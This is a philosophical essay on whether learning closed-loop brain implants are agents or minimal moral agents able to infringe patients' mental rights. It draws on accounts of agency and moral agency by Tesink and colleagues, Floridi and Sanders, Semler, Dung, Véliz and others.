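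If he is right, "uses machine learning" is too broad a description. A seizure detector that engineers train on recordings labelled by doctors learns in much the way AlexNet did. Its pulses change the signal it reads next, but its training does not account for that. A bandit controller is a less clear case. It learns from the results of its own outputs, but in its simplest form it does not learn how using one setting can make another work better afterward.

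A device that learns in the right way is an agent, but that alone does not make it a moral agent. The bird acts when it eats the pellets, yet nobody thinks it does anything wrong.

### What Tesink and colleagues assume

Tesink and colleagues rely mainly on the functionalists to argue from agency to moral agency. They follow Floridi and Sanders in holding that a moral agent needs no internal mental states, and they adopt the engineer's sense of autonomy from Sullins. They cite Fossa for the idea that moral agency comes in degrees, and Kellmeyer and colleagues for the application to brain devices.

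Tesink and colleagues define a system as having minimal moral agency if it acts autonomously (in the engineering sense), interactively and adaptively. It need not be conscious or have human-like intentions. They add that such a system could infringe rights without being morally responsible, because infringing a right "arguably" takes a weaker sort of moral agency than responsibility does. Their definition improves on the 2016 argument by leaving out unpredictability.

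Tesink and colleagues' definition of minimal moral agency omits Floridi and Sanders's requirement that a moral agent be capable of causing moral good or evil. They mention this requirement only when describing Floridi and Sanders's account. Read literally, their definition would make any program that learns to play noughts and crosses a moral agent. They probably took the moral effects for granted, since an implant that alters someone's mood can obviously do good or harm.

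Their own example of the cat that contaminates the drinking water is a harder problem for them. Their definition, like Floridi and Sanders's, seems to make the cat a moral agent, yet they say the cat is unlikely to infringe anyone's rights, because only a moral agent that can act according to moral rules can do that. Either the cat does infringe the drinker's rights, or infringing a right requires something their definition leaves out, in which case they still have to show that an implant has it.

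They could reply that an implant acts according to moral rules if its designers build in limits, such as a maximum current or a list of forbidden targets. But this is a weak sense of acting according to a rule, because the cat would also comply in this sense if a fence surrounded the water tank.

Tesink and colleagues openly assume that closed-loop devices can be minimal moral agents, and they call the debate "far from settled". They also mention practical reasons for treating devices as agents, but they do not base the status on these alone. Their own argument is that if a device is a minimal moral agent and remains a separate agent from its user, it can infringe her mental rights when its stimulation goes beyond her consent.

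The article's conclusion, that these systems can be moral agents on several accounts of moral agency, sounds slightly stronger. It is a fair summary of what those accounts imply, but not an argument that they are correct, so it is a misreading to cite the article as having shown that brain implants are moral agents.

*AJOB Neuroscience* published the paper by Tesink and colleagues as a target article, a format that normally invites commentaries from other scholars. None has been found so far. The Philosophy Paperboy, a website that tracks new philosophy papers, lists 30 items from the journal between 31 August and 19 November 2026, and none has a title identifiable as a reply to the paper. Most of the October commentaries appear to concern mental-health chatbots, brain stimulation for obesity, or the labelling of dementia symptoms.

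### The argument in steps

Neither article sets out the whole argument formally. Put together, with learning in place of unpredictability, it runs as follows.

1. **Some closed-loop brain devices have learning controllers.** This is a question of fact. Both articles are largely about devices that were in development or still to come, so it may be false of the implants that patients have now.
2. **A device that learns from the results of its outputs, and that nobody else controls, is an agent.** Some philosophers think that even minimal agency takes more than this. Defenders of the tool view say that the people who design and program the device are the only agents involved.
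3. **An agent that can cause moral good or harm is a moral agent, even if it isn't conscious and has no grasp of right and wrong.** The standard account denies this.
4. **Stimulating someone's brain can cause moral good or harm.** Hardly anyone disputes this.
5. **So some closed-loop brain devices are moral agents.**
6. **A moral agent can infringe a right even if it could never be open to blame.** Critics reply that only something capable of responsibility can infringe a right.
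7. **The device is a separate agent from its user.** This is doubtful if the device helps to produce the intentions on which she acts.
8. **Some of its stimulation affects her mind in ways that she did not consent to.** Whether this is true depends on what a patient agrees to when she accepts a device that learns.
9. **So the device can infringe her mental rights.**

One can accept the argument as far as the fifth step and reject the rest. Even someone who accepts every premise can doubt the conclusion if "moral agent" changes meaning partway through. Functionalists use the term for any agent that can cause moral good or harm. People who say that rights hold only against moral agents usually use it for someone who could consider those rights when deciding what to do.

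## What the least demanding kind of agency requires

A device can't be even a minimal moral agent unless it is an agent, and philosophers disagree about what agency requires. Some require beliefs and intentions. Others think a system need only keep itself in existence, learn from the results of its actions, or hold some quantity near a target.

A patient with Parkinson's disease might have an implant with a bandit controller like the one Gupta and colleagues tested in simulation. The controller keeps a running average of how well each stimulation setting has reduced the brain rhythm that accompanies her symptoms, and after a few weeks it mostly uses the setting with the best average. People chose the settings it may try and the score it uses to compare them. Does this implant act when it changes the current?

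### Actions and their mental causes

On the standard theory of action, usually associated with the philosopher Donald Davidson, an event is an action if mental states cause it in the right way. When a woman raises her arm because she sees a friend and wants to greet him, that is an action, but it would not be one if a gust of wind lifted her arm.

The words "in the right way" exclude flukes. Tesink and colleagues mention a man who intends to pull a trigger and is so frightened by his intention that his finger trembles and pulls it. His intention caused the shot, but he did not fire the gun in the ordinary sense. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

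An implant could have deviant causal chains too. Suppose the controller selects a stronger pulse, and the computation overheats a component, which fails and happens to release a pulse of exactly that strength. An engineer would call this a malfunction, even though the selection caused the pulse. Normally the selection causes the pulse through the output circuit, so the implant has something like the right causal route, but it may lack mental states at the start of that route.

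Tesink and colleagues describe the implant as having a "belief" that stimulation is necessary and an "intention" to stimulate in a certain way. The quotation marks are theirs, and they don't argue that the implant literally has these states. If it does, it is an agent under the standard theory. Otherwise, its pulses are things that happen in it, much like heartbeats in a person. We can't determine which is true from the theory alone, because it includes no account of what a belief is.

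### Beliefs as aids to prediction

Daniel Dennett's account of belief is one of the easiest for machines to satisfy. Semler (2025) explains in *On Artificial Moral Agency* that Dennett distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. We can apply the laws of physics (the physical stance), use our knowledge of what the thing is for and how it works (the design stance), or assume that it has beliefs and desires and will do what makes sense in light of them (the intentional stance).

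All three apply to the implant. One could predict its next pulse from the charge in its circuits, from the fact that it uses the setting with the best average, or by assuming that it wants to calm the rhythm and thinks 130 pulses a second will do it.

On Dennett's view, something has beliefs if the intentional stance works well enough on it. Semler distinguishes three versions of "well enough". If the stance only has to be possible, volcanoes have beliefs, since one can always say they erupt because they want to. If the stance has to be indispensable, people might not have beliefs, since neuroscience could in principle explain their behaviour without it. She thinks the most plausible version, which is also Dennett's, is that the stance has to be useful. Roughly, it should give a simpler explanation that still predicts accurately in a wide range of circumstances.

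List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, compares AI systems to companies and other organised groups. A group can hold a view that none of its members holds, and he considers it "explanatorily indispensable" to ascribe beliefs and goals to such groups. He tentatively argues that some AI systems, like companies, could qualify as responsible agents under certain conditions. This goes further than the claim about implants, which is that they are agents that can do wrong without being responsible.

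Dennett applied the intentional stance to chess computers, because the easiest way to predict one is to assume that it knows the rules and wants to win. Semler replies that this is only a rough shorthand. Her example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. If the rules of chess changed after its training ended, AlphaZero would keep playing by the old rules no matter how many games it lost. Attributing a false belief to it would not predict this, because a person with that belief would correct it after losing a few games or reading the new rules. To predict what AlphaZero will do, one needs to know when its training stopped. Semler concludes that a genuine artificial agent would have to keep learning after deployment.

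That conclusion gives defenders of a learning implant their best reply. Suppose the patient's disease progresses and her usual setting stops working. A frozen controller would keep using it until a doctor intervened. The bandit controller would record worse results, lowering the average for that setting, and switch to another. Someone who had predicted that it would "find out" and "change its mind" would have been right, so the objection to AlphaZero does not apply here.

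I don't think this is enough to give the bandit controller beliefs, because Semler also argues that the design stance picks out the same patterns of behaviour without them. "It uses the setting with the best average" is as short as any statement about what the implant wants and thinks, and it is more precise, since we can use it to predict when the implant will switch. A lower-level explanation doesn't always make a higher-level one false. A piano produces harmony even though we can describe it as hammers striking strings, an example Semler takes from Millière and Buckner. But if something has beliefs only when it is useful to ascribe them, the case that a system this simple has any is weak. The case might be stronger for a controller that also took account of sleep, medication and movement.

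The interpretive view also has an awkward consequence similar to that of levels of abstraction. A manufacturer could strengthen the case that its implant is an agent by making the controller harder to understand, because ascribing beliefs is most useful when we don't understand how a system works.

### Beliefs as representations

Other philosophers hold that beliefs are internal states that represent things in the world, whether or not anyone finds it useful to ascribe them. Semler argues that existing AI systems lack beliefs on this view too. Most of her evidence concerns language models, and only some of it applies to implants.

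One of her objections is that language models may have no connection to the things their words refer to. She retells a thought experiment by Bender and Koller about a very intelligent octopus that taps a cable between two islands. It learns to impersonate one of the islanders by studying the messages. But when the other islander is in danger and asks how to make a weapon from the materials at hand, the octopus can't help, because it has only learned how words go together.

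The implant does not have this problem, since its electrodes touch the brain. Semler reports two widely accepted conditions for a state to refer to something in the world. The two must be causally connected, and the state must have the kind of history that makes error possible. The implant arguably meets both. Brain activity causes its readings, and a reading is wrong if it registers electrical noise from a muscle as the brain rhythm.

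Her other objections are more of a problem for the implant. Following the philosopher Jerry Fodor, she expects beliefs to combine as they do in ordinary reasoning. Someone who believes that the shop closes at six, and that it is now half past six, will conclude that the shop is shut. The bandit controller stores a number for each setting. It can compare these numbers, but it can't combine them to reach a conclusion about something else.

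Semler also doubts that a system trained on correlations has the concepts it appears to have. A program that seems to recognise dogs may be responding to something in the background of the pictures. Similarly, the implant responds to a rhythm that usually accompanies the patient's symptoms, and it would go on suppressing that rhythm even if the two stopped occurring together.

She cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which language models were bad at arithmetic and struggled to use tools, but current models are much better at both. This weakens her conclusion about AI systems in general, but it does not support counting the implant as an agent, because the implant's controller is far simpler than any language model. The controller may represent the brain rhythm, but it probably has no beliefs about it. If so, the controller does not act, according to the standard theory.

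### Norms of one's own

Many biologists and philosophers would call a bacterium an agent, and nobody needs to suppose that it has beliefs. In 2009 Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, proposed three conditions that a bacterium meets and many machines do not:

- An agent defines itself as an individual, distinct from its surroundings.
- It is an active source of what happens between it and those surroundings.
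- It regulates this activity by norms of its own.

A bacterium continually rebuilds itself, including the membrane that separates it from the water. It swims by rotating filaments called flagella and steers by changing how often they reverse direction. It has norms because it must find food and avoid poison to stay alive, and whether it succeeds does not depend on anyone's opinion.

Two of their other examples are medical. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of her tremor, but the tremor does not follow any norm of hers, so it is not an action. When a doctor operates on a patient, the result may be good by the norms of the patient's body, but the patient is not the source of it.

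The second condition was the hardest to make precise. Barandiaran and colleagues considered defining the source of an action as whatever supplies the energy, but a gliding bird uses the energy of the wind. They also considered statistical measures of which side influences the other. But someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in much the same way for most of the descent. They settled on the idea that an agent changes the conditions of its own interaction with its surroundings:

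dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical because the agent and the environment each affect the other. The third applies only for a period T, when the agent's state changes some of the conditions, p. The diver does this when she pushes off from the edge, and then she falls under gravity.

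For the implant, S would be the controller's state, E the brain's activity and p the stimulation setting. By changing the setting, the controller changes how the implant and the brain affect each other from then on, so the implant plausibly meets the second condition. It doesn't meet the first, because a manufacturer assembled it and nothing it does keeps its casing and circuits together.

A learning implant may seem to fail the third condition, that a system have norms of its own, because people chose the implant's target. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) accept that basic agency does not require consciousness, but deny that current machine-learning systems have it, partly because these systems pursue objectives that someone set in advance.

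But a bacterium did not choose its goals either, since it inherited them from earlier bacteria. A better objection is that nothing is at stake for the implant. A bacterium dies if it keeps swimming the wrong way, but an implant that stimulates badly for a month is undamaged, even though the patient suffers.

Doctors switch off or remove implants that work badly, so a defender could argue that the implant's survival depends on its performance. But that norm comes from the doctors' judgment, and Barandiaran and colleagues explicitly say that an observer's standards are not enough. The controller also does nothing to avoid removal.

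Battery power is a more promising candidate. Gupta and colleagues' controller learns to use less of it, and an implant with a flat battery stops working. But the implant does not fall apart when it stops, and it can start again once someone restores the power, whereas a bacterium that has starved to death cannot be revived. The controller also saves power only because its designers included power use in its score. If they had left it out, the controller would have drained the battery just as readily.

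Learning does not solve this problem, because it changes the controller's settings but not the score. Barandiaran and colleagues add in a footnote that a subsystem acts as an external constraint on the whole system if it regulates by a fixed norm, independent of the whole system's state.

They do not restrict agency to living things. They allow that other self-sustaining processes, such as patterns of brain activity or social habits, might qualify, and they leave room for artificial agents. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, applies the same approach to everything from protocells (simple precursors of living cells) to human autonomy. But today's implants do not sustain themselves in this way, so they are not agents on the biological view, however well they learn.

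### Does agency depend on a frame of reference?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can apply conditions like these without first making some arbitrary choices, which they call a reference frame. Most of them work at Google DeepMind. They take their conditions largely from Barandiaran and colleagues, but divide the one about norms into two, having a goal and adapting one's behaviour to pursue it. Applied to the implant, the choices would be roughly these:

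- **The boundary.** One could draw it around the controller alone, or include the electrodes, the battery or the doctor's programming device.
- **The source of the action.** Whether a causal model contains an agent depends on which variables one puts in the model. Someone who includes the designers' decisions may trace a pulse back to them, while someone who leaves them out may trace it only to the controller.
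- **The goal.** One can describe anything that produces outputs as pursuing a goal. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could have the goal of setting it to 20°, so one needs some principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
- **Adaptation.** A fixed-rule controller gives different outputs for different inputs, but always the same output for the same input. One can call it adaptive for the first reason or non-adaptive for the second.

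Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and say that a formal proof remains to be done. It is more convincing for thermostats than for bacteria. Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to define its own boundary so that they do not have to rely on an observer. They argue that if every agent needed an observer to pick it out, that observer would need another, and so on without end. Abel and colleagues show that people can draw boundaries in many ways, but they do not explain why the boundary a living cell produces for itself is no better than the others.

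Even if agency depends on a frame, agency need not be arbitrary. Speed depends on a frame too, yet a driver who is stationary relative to her car can still break the speed limit, because the limit applies to her speed relative to the road. There may also be a correct frame for deciding whether something can infringe a right. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, though they suggest it might be the one that best predicts or explains a system's behaviour.

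The implant does not produce its own boundary, so the argument about frames applies fully to it. Anyone who claims that it is or isn't an agent should be able to defend the frame they are using.

### Learning what leads to what

As Semler explains Butlin's account of agency, an agent learns to choose its outputs for what they contribute over a series of steps, not only for their immediate results. The account requires neither beliefs nor a body that has to keep itself alive.

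Suppose the implant chooses between settings A and B each evening, and always uses the same gentle setting overnight. A reduces the rhythm more during the evening, but it leaves the brain less responsive, so the overnight stimulation does little. In arbitrary units, the reductions are:

| Evening setting | Evening | Overnight | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 8 |

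A simple bandit controller that scores each choice by its immediate result will learn to use A. A controller with full reinforcement learning can learn to use B, which makes the evening slightly worse but the night much better. Only the second controller clearly counts as an agent on Butlin's account.

Butlin makes the stronger claim that model-based systems act for reasons in a minimal sense. These systems learn what is likely to follow from each output and use this to look ahead. Given the controller's goal, the fact that B leaves the brain responsive counts in favour of B, and the controller chooses B on the basis of that fact. Dung replies in *Understanding Artificial Agency* that philosophers usually take acting for reasons to involve beliefs and probably the ability to reflect on one's reasons.

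Researchers at DeepMind have proposed a related definition, also reported by Semler, on which an agent is a system that would have come to behave differently if its outputs had affected the world differently. Suppose the surgeon had placed the electrodes in a slightly different position, so that high frequencies made the patient's rhythm worse. A learning controller would come to avoid high frequencies, but a frozen one would keep using them unless its engineers had known about the difference when they trained it. For this reason, the researchers count a reinforcement learning system as an agent only together with the process that created it, and they count thermostats on the same terms.

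The learning view and the biological view disagree mainly about whether an agent's goals have to be its own. Butlin's systems can pursue a score that people wrote. One could defend this by pointing out that a taxi driver acts even though the passenger chooses the destination. A good reply from the biological view is that the driver has her own reasons for taking the job, while the implant has no such reasons. But this shows only that the implant is a very different kind of agent from the driver, unless one already accepts that every agent must have something at stake.

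### Dung's five dimensions

Dung thinks that no single account captures everything we want from the idea of agency. Instead of a yes or no, he gives each system a profile on five dimensions. He does not discuss brain implants, but his descriptions suggest roughly this profile for one that learns:

| Dimension | What it measures | A learning implant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal-directedness | Whether the system seeks out certain states and maintains them despite disturbances | Low: it keeps the rhythm down as conditions change |
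| Autonomy | Whether it starts its own behaviour, and how far it relies on learning rather than built-in knowledge | Moderate: it needs no prompting and learns which settings work, but not what to aim for |
| Efficacy | Whether it affects the world without human help | Fairly high: it acts directly on the brain, but doctors supervise it |
| Planning | Whether it has learned to take steps that pay off later, and how far ahead it can plan | None with a simple bandit controller, minimal with full reinforcement learning |
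| Intentionality | Whether it can act for reasons, in the demanding sense that involves beliefs and reflection | None |

A highly goal-directed system represents what each action leads to separately from how valuable that outcome is. The implant scores low on goal-directedness because its bandit controller learns only a single number for each setting, which combines the effect on the rhythm with the power used.

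Suppose a doctor decides that battery life now matters twice as much. A system that stored the two effects separately could work out the new best setting at once, but the bandit controller would have to try the settings again. Psychologists run a similar test on animals, in which they teach an animal to perform an action for food, make the food less desirable, and see whether the animal performs the action less often before it can relearn.

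Dung holds that a minimal degree of goal-directedness makes something an agent. He follows Dennett in holding that a system has a goal if ascribing one helps to predict, understand or control what it does. All living things qualify, and so do chess programs. A pocket calculator doesn't, because it doesn't keep seeking out or maintaining any state.

A fixed-rule stimulator that adjusts its current to hold a rhythm near a target would probably qualify too. If so, an implant does not need to learn to be an agent. Learning makes it more autonomous and, in some designs, gives it a little ability to plan. If the standard for agency is this low, it is easier to defend the claim that learning implants are agents, but many ordinary devices are agents too.

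On Dung's account, one system has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. A chess program plans far better than the implant, but it affects only a game, while the implant directly affects someone's brain. So neither has more agency overall. A profile of scores describes the implant better than a yes or no would. But if a right holds only against agents, applying it requires a threshold for agency, and bacteria meet the only one Dung offers.

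### Minimal agency and moral agency

Dung sets moral agency aside because he thinks it involves acting on moral reasons, which agency in general does not require. His account therefore does not support the claim that implants are minimal moral agents.

Tesink and colleagues cite Manna and Nath for the idea of minimal agency. In the 2021 paper that they quote, Manna and Nath describe a capacity for goal-directed behaviour that does not require "genuine intentional states like any biological being". This is a claim about agency, but it could easily be misread as a claim about moral agency. Manna and Nath are sceptical that machines can be moral agents, at least of the kind that Immanuel Kant had in mind. In *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), they argue that Kantian machines are not feasible, because acting from duty requires freedom of the will. Someone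 who rejects Kant's demanding account of morality could still hold that a machine is a lesser kind of moral agent, but would need a separate argument for it.

Semler finds a similar gap in Butlin's account. She argues that even if some reinforcement learning systems act for reasons, they do not act for moral reasons. Her example is a chatbot trained on human ratings, which avoids sexist answers because the raters gave them low scores. If the raters had preferred sexist answers, it would have learned to give those instead.

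The same is true of the implant. If its score includes only the brain rhythm and the power used, an unwanted change in the patient's mood doesn't affect which setting it selects. If its designers added mood to the score, the implant would learn to avoid such changes, but it would do so because they lowered the score. It would learn to produce them if the designers reversed the sign of mood in the score.

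## The view that a moral agent needs moral concepts or consciousness

A controller doesn't understand what is wrong with causing unwanted mood changes, since it would learn to cause them if someone flipped a sign in its score, so blaming it would be absurd. Many philosophers conclude that it can't be a moral agent either, because they equate being a moral agent with being able to be responsible for one's actions. Anyone who calls an implant a minimal moral agent has to separate moral agency from responsibility, and so needs cases in which someone acts wrongly but could never have been to blame.

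### Wrongdoing without responsibility

Floridi and Sanders use the example of Oedipus, who in the Greek legend kills his father and marries his mother without knowing who they are. They call him the source of an evil for which he is not responsible. Semler agrees with their general point but doubts the example, since Oedipus is plausibly capable of responsibility. Oedipus is an ordinary adult with an excuse, like a guest who takes the wrong coat by mistake.

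Floridi and Sanders also say that their critics confuse identifying a moral agent with evaluating it as a responsible one. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, replies that morality is entirely evaluative, so identifying someone as a moral agent already means treating her as a proper target of praise or blame. But calling an act wrong is also an evaluation, so one can agree that moral agents are open to evaluation and still doubt that every moral evaluation assigns praise or blame.

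Semler has better examples than that of Oedipus. She calls something a deontic moral agent if its actions can be morally right or wrong ("deontic" means related to duty), and a responsible moral agent if it can also deserve blame. She thinks some deontic moral agents are not responsible moral agents.

One is Lennie, from John Steinbeck's novel *Of Mice and Men*, an example she takes from the philosopher Michael McKenna. Lennie is an adult with a serious cognitive impairment who kills animals, and eventually a person, without meaning to. He knows, up to a point, that he has done something wrong. Older children are similar. Adults expect them to meet basic moral standards but don't hold them fully responsible, either legally or morally.

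Her other main case is a psychopath who knows which kinds of acts are wrong but can't appreciate why that should matter to him. When he hurts someone, he acts wrongly, yet it would be strange to hold him fully responsible. Real psychopaths may not fit this description. Semler notes that there are few studies and their results often conflict, and that researchers don't know whether psychopaths believe the moral judgments they report.

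One could object that no separate category is needed, because a child is responsible to a small degree. Semler accepts that responsibility comes in degrees, but denies that being open to moral assessment does. Even if an act is only partly wrong, whoever did it is fully the kind of being whose acts can be wrong. If she is right, Tesink and colleagues can't support their claim by saying that an implant has a little moral agency.

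Semler also argues from excuses. Suppose someone coerces Kanav into stealing a coworker's dog. The theft is still wrong, even though he isn't responsible for it. Since a single act can be wrong without the agent being responsible for it, she infers that there could be agents who can do wrong but can never be responsible for it.

A critic could accept the example but suggest that an act can be wrong only if the agent is capable of responsibility in general, with an excuse then removing the blame in a particular case. Semler finds this implausible because it makes a simple capacity depend on a more sophisticated one that the agent isn't using. But some rules do seem to work like that. A chess player who absent-mindedly slides a bishop along a row has made an illegal move, while a toddler who does the same hasn't, because the toddler isn't playing chess.

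The comparison supports Semler, though. A beginner who knows how bishops move but has no idea why anyone would care can still make an illegal move. Breaking a rule seems to take some grasp of it, but much less than the full appreciation that responsibility requires.

One could also object that Lennie and the child are not moral agents at all, and that people only talk as if they were. When people say that a malfunctioning computer has done the wrong thing, they mean that it failed to perform its function, as a seizure implant does when it mistakes electrical noise for a seizure, and this isn't a moral criticism. Perhaps adults call a child's punch wrong only to teach the child. Semler replies that people say the same of an imaginary child, whom nobody can teach, and of psychopaths, whom nobody expects to learn.

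These replies make it plausible that some people can act wrongly without being open to blame. But these people all have some idea of right and wrong, so their cases don't show that something with no such idea can act wrongly.

### Ice, a lion and a toddler

Semler sets a higher threshold for acting wrongly than Floridi and Sanders do, and she reaches it by rejecting lower ones. If anything that caused harm were a moral agent, a patch of ice would be one when a pedestrian slipped on it and was hurt. Floridi and Sanders can exclude the ice because it doesn't meet their criteria for agency. But if any agent that could cause harm were a moral agent, a lion would be one, and its killing of a gazelle would be open to moral judgment. Semler thinks this is a mistake because the lion, though an agent, has no concept of killing as wrong.

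Following moral rules isn't enough either. Semler imagines a toddler who shares his toys only because other children will then play with him. He would refuse if that got him more playtime, so he isn't following the rule as a moral rule. A controller whose score includes the patient's mood is in much the same position.

The toddler lacks moral concepts, such as the concept of wrongness. Semler doesn't commit to one theory of what it takes to have a concept, but she suggests some tests. Someone who can think that lying is wrong and that hitting is painful should also be able to think that hitting is wrong. They should be able to recognise the same thing in different situations and connect it with related ideas. Someone with moral concepts should also be able to tell moral rules, such as not hitting a classmate, from mere conventions, such as wearing the right uniform.

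On this view, a two-year-old who bites another child doesn't act wrongly, but an older child who punches a classmate does. Semler accepts that the boundary between the two cases is vague.

She also requires intentional action, as the standard theory of action understands it, so the minimal agency of a bacterium or a simple reinforcement learning system is not enough. To be responsible, an agent must also be able to respond to moral reasons as moral reasons and to understand how those reasons fit together. She thinks Huckleberry Finn has only the first capacity. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck responds to the right reasons when he protects Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but he doesn't understand those reasons and believes he ought to turn Jim in.

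| Case | Acts intentionally | Has moral concepts | Can act wrongly | What is missing for responsibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ice | No | No | No | Everything |
| Lion | Yes | No | No | Moral concepts and all that builds on them |
| Toddler | Yes | No | No | Moral concepts and all that builds on them |
| Lennie | Yes | Some | Yes | Moral understanding |
| Psychopath, as Semler describes him | Yes | Some | Yes | Responsiveness to moral reasons |
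| Huckleberry Finn | Yes | Yes | Yes | Moral understanding |
| Typical adult | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing |

Semler argues that moral concepts matter because it would be unfair to hold agents to standards they can't understand. A good functionalist reply is that this might be unfair to a lion or a toddler, but an implant, assuming it has no interests, can't be treated unfairly or harmed by the judgment that it acted wrongly.

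Semler could answer that fairness isn't the only reason for her threshold. A moral standard is meant to guide what an agent does, and it can't guide something that can't recognise it as a standard. If people build an implant so that its outputs conform to the standard, the standard has guided the people rather than the implant. This seems to be the stronger reason, although a functionalist who sees moral standards only as a way of sorting good outputs from bad ones will not accept it.

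### A controller that handles signals and rewards

The bandit controller probably has no beliefs, in which case it fails Semler's requirement of intentional action. Even if it does believe that 130 pulses a second works best, it has no concept of a patient, harm or permission, so it cannot think that a stimulation is wrong.

Engineers could not give the controller the concept of consent just by adding a variable with that name. They could set the variable to 1 for effects the patient has agreed to and 0 for all others, and have the controller multiply its score by that number. The controller would then learn to avoid settings with effects she hasn't agreed to, but it would behave in exactly the same way if the variable were called "casing temperature". The name "consent" reminds the engineers what the number is for, but it doesn't enable the controller to recognize that reading the patient's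 diary without asking would be wrong for a related reason.

Semler's distinction allows for the status that Tesink and colleagues want for closed-loop devices, but her conditions for that status exclude any device whose controller handles only signals and rewards, however well it learns.

Language models are a different case because they handle moral language all the time. Semler concluded in January 2025 that AI systems had only a minimal level of the moral competence that moral agency requires. That conclusion may be out of date for language models, which have improved greatly since then. Their progress doesn't make the bandit controller any more morally competent, because the controller doesn't process language. Even if a manufacturer paired an implant with a language model that could discuss consent intelligently with the patient, the model's grasp of consent would affect the stimulation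 only if it helped to choose the settings.

The philosopher James Moor's classification of machines clarifies the remaining disagreement. As Semler and Véliz describe it, an ethical impact agent merely has effects that matter morally. An implicit ethical agent has ethical safeguards built in, an explicit one can work out for itself what is right, and a full ethical agent also has consciousness and free will. An implant is an ethical impact agent, and a cap on its current could make it an implicit one. Semler doesn't count either as a moral agent. Véliz argues that nothing can be an explicit ethical agent without being able to feel, so on her view engineers could not make an implant one by writing a better controller.

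### Blame and the capacity for shame

Defenders of the standard account usually have phenomenal consciousness in mind when they say that a moral agent must be conscious. This is the felt side of experience, such as the way pain hurts. Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, sets out the account as two capacities. One is free choice. If someone injects you with a drug that makes you helplessly angry, you haven't freely chosen what you do next. The other is knowledge of right and wrong, which takes four abilities:

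- understanding moral concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible"
- grasping basic principles, such as the one against intentionally harming people who have done nothing to warrant it
- recognising which facts make a principle relevant
- applying the principle correctly in clear cases.

Himma thinks that both capacities presuppose consciousness, though neither is defined in terms of it. He argues that a moral agent is accountable for what it does, and that anything accountable is a suitable target for praise, censure, reward and punishment. These responses are rational only toward beings that can feel something like pride or shame, so he concludes that a moral agent must be conscious.

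Someone who believes in minimal moral agents will reject the first step, because a minimal moral agent is not accountable. Himma treats the step as part of what "moral agent" means and can cite standard reference works in support. That is a good reason to think the implant isn't a moral agent in the usual sense, but it doesn't show that the implant can't act wrongly, unless Lennie and the psychopath can't either.

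The claim about pride and shame is also open to doubt. People condemn dictators who died long ago and can no longer feel anything, although the dictators could feel shame when they acted. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that a useful military robot would need to interpret people's expressions of blame and respond to them appropriately. If so, blaming a robot might make sense as a way to change what it does.

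However, this use of blame is too minimal to support the view that an implant is a moral agent. Suppose a patient could press a button whenever stimulation upset her, and each press lowered the current setting's score. The controller would respond to her complaint, but pressing the button would be no more like blaming someone than turning down a thermostat is.

### Understanding pain without feeling it

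In philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves the same way but feels nothing. Véliz asks whether such a creature could be a moral agent. Her moral zombies give to charity and betray their friends just as people do, but never feel guilt, empathy or pain. She thinks algorithms are something like partial moral zombies, because they can replace people in some tasks and there is not enough evidence that they feel anything.

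Véliz argues that a moral agent must respond to moral reasons, and that doing so requires caring about what is at stake. She thinks nobody can care about another person's suffering without some sense of what pleasure and pain are like. She doesn't require experience of every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can feel for a woman in labour. But a being that has never felt anything has no experience through which to understand another's pain. If a robot offers to carry a woman's heavy shopping, it does so because it is following an instruction, not because her arms are sore.

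Véliz says that a program that follows instructions pursues proxies for what matters morally. An engineer who wanted a robot not to make people suffer might program it not to make them cry, but vaccinating a child can be right even if it makes the child cry. A learning implant's score is also a proxy, because it uses a brain rhythm to stand in for the patient's symptoms, and relieving those symptoms is only part of what is good for her.

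Much of Véliz's evidence concerns algorithms' inability to question their goals, rather than their inability to feel. Some algorithms find customers for expensive, low-quality colleges by looking for people in poor areas who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. Such an algorithm can't decide that the work is immoral and quit. An implant can't object to its score either. These systems can neither feel nor reconsider their goals, so their failure to be moral agents doesn't show that moral agency requires feeling.

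Zombies are a better test because they would at least appear to reconsider their goals. Véliz is more cautious about them. Suppose a zombie stops treading on a woman's foot when she says it hurts. Véliz says it is unclear whether the zombie is responding to that reason.

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that a moral agent need not be conscious. She goes through the capacities that moral agency requires and tries to show that each could exist without felt experience. Intentional action is the easiest case. A woman's belief that Switzerland is a country leads her to pack a passport for a trip to Zurich, but having that belief doesn't feel like anything. Desires are harder because wanting something often has a feel, but someone can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without any special feeling.

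A being that had never felt pain would lack part of the concept of pain. Semler replies that it could still know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad and that pain changes how people behave. People rely on the same knowledge when they think about someone else's pain. The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno compares moral emotions to seeing colours. A blind person with a device that identifies light frequencies could draw many correct conclusions about red, but in his view would miss some of what the word means. Semler answers that the blind person still has the concept of red, and can learn that people associate it with anger.

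To respond to moral reasons, an agent must notice the relevant facts, treat them as counting for or against an action, and adjust what it does. Semler imagines a man choosing between two routes home. Taking the shorter one would injure a bystander. The man has to notice this and count it against taking that route, and he would choose differently if the bystander weren't there. None of this obviously requires a feeling. Véliz says a moral agent must feel the pull of a reason, but Semler points out that feelings can also pull people the wrong way, as when self-interest is involved.

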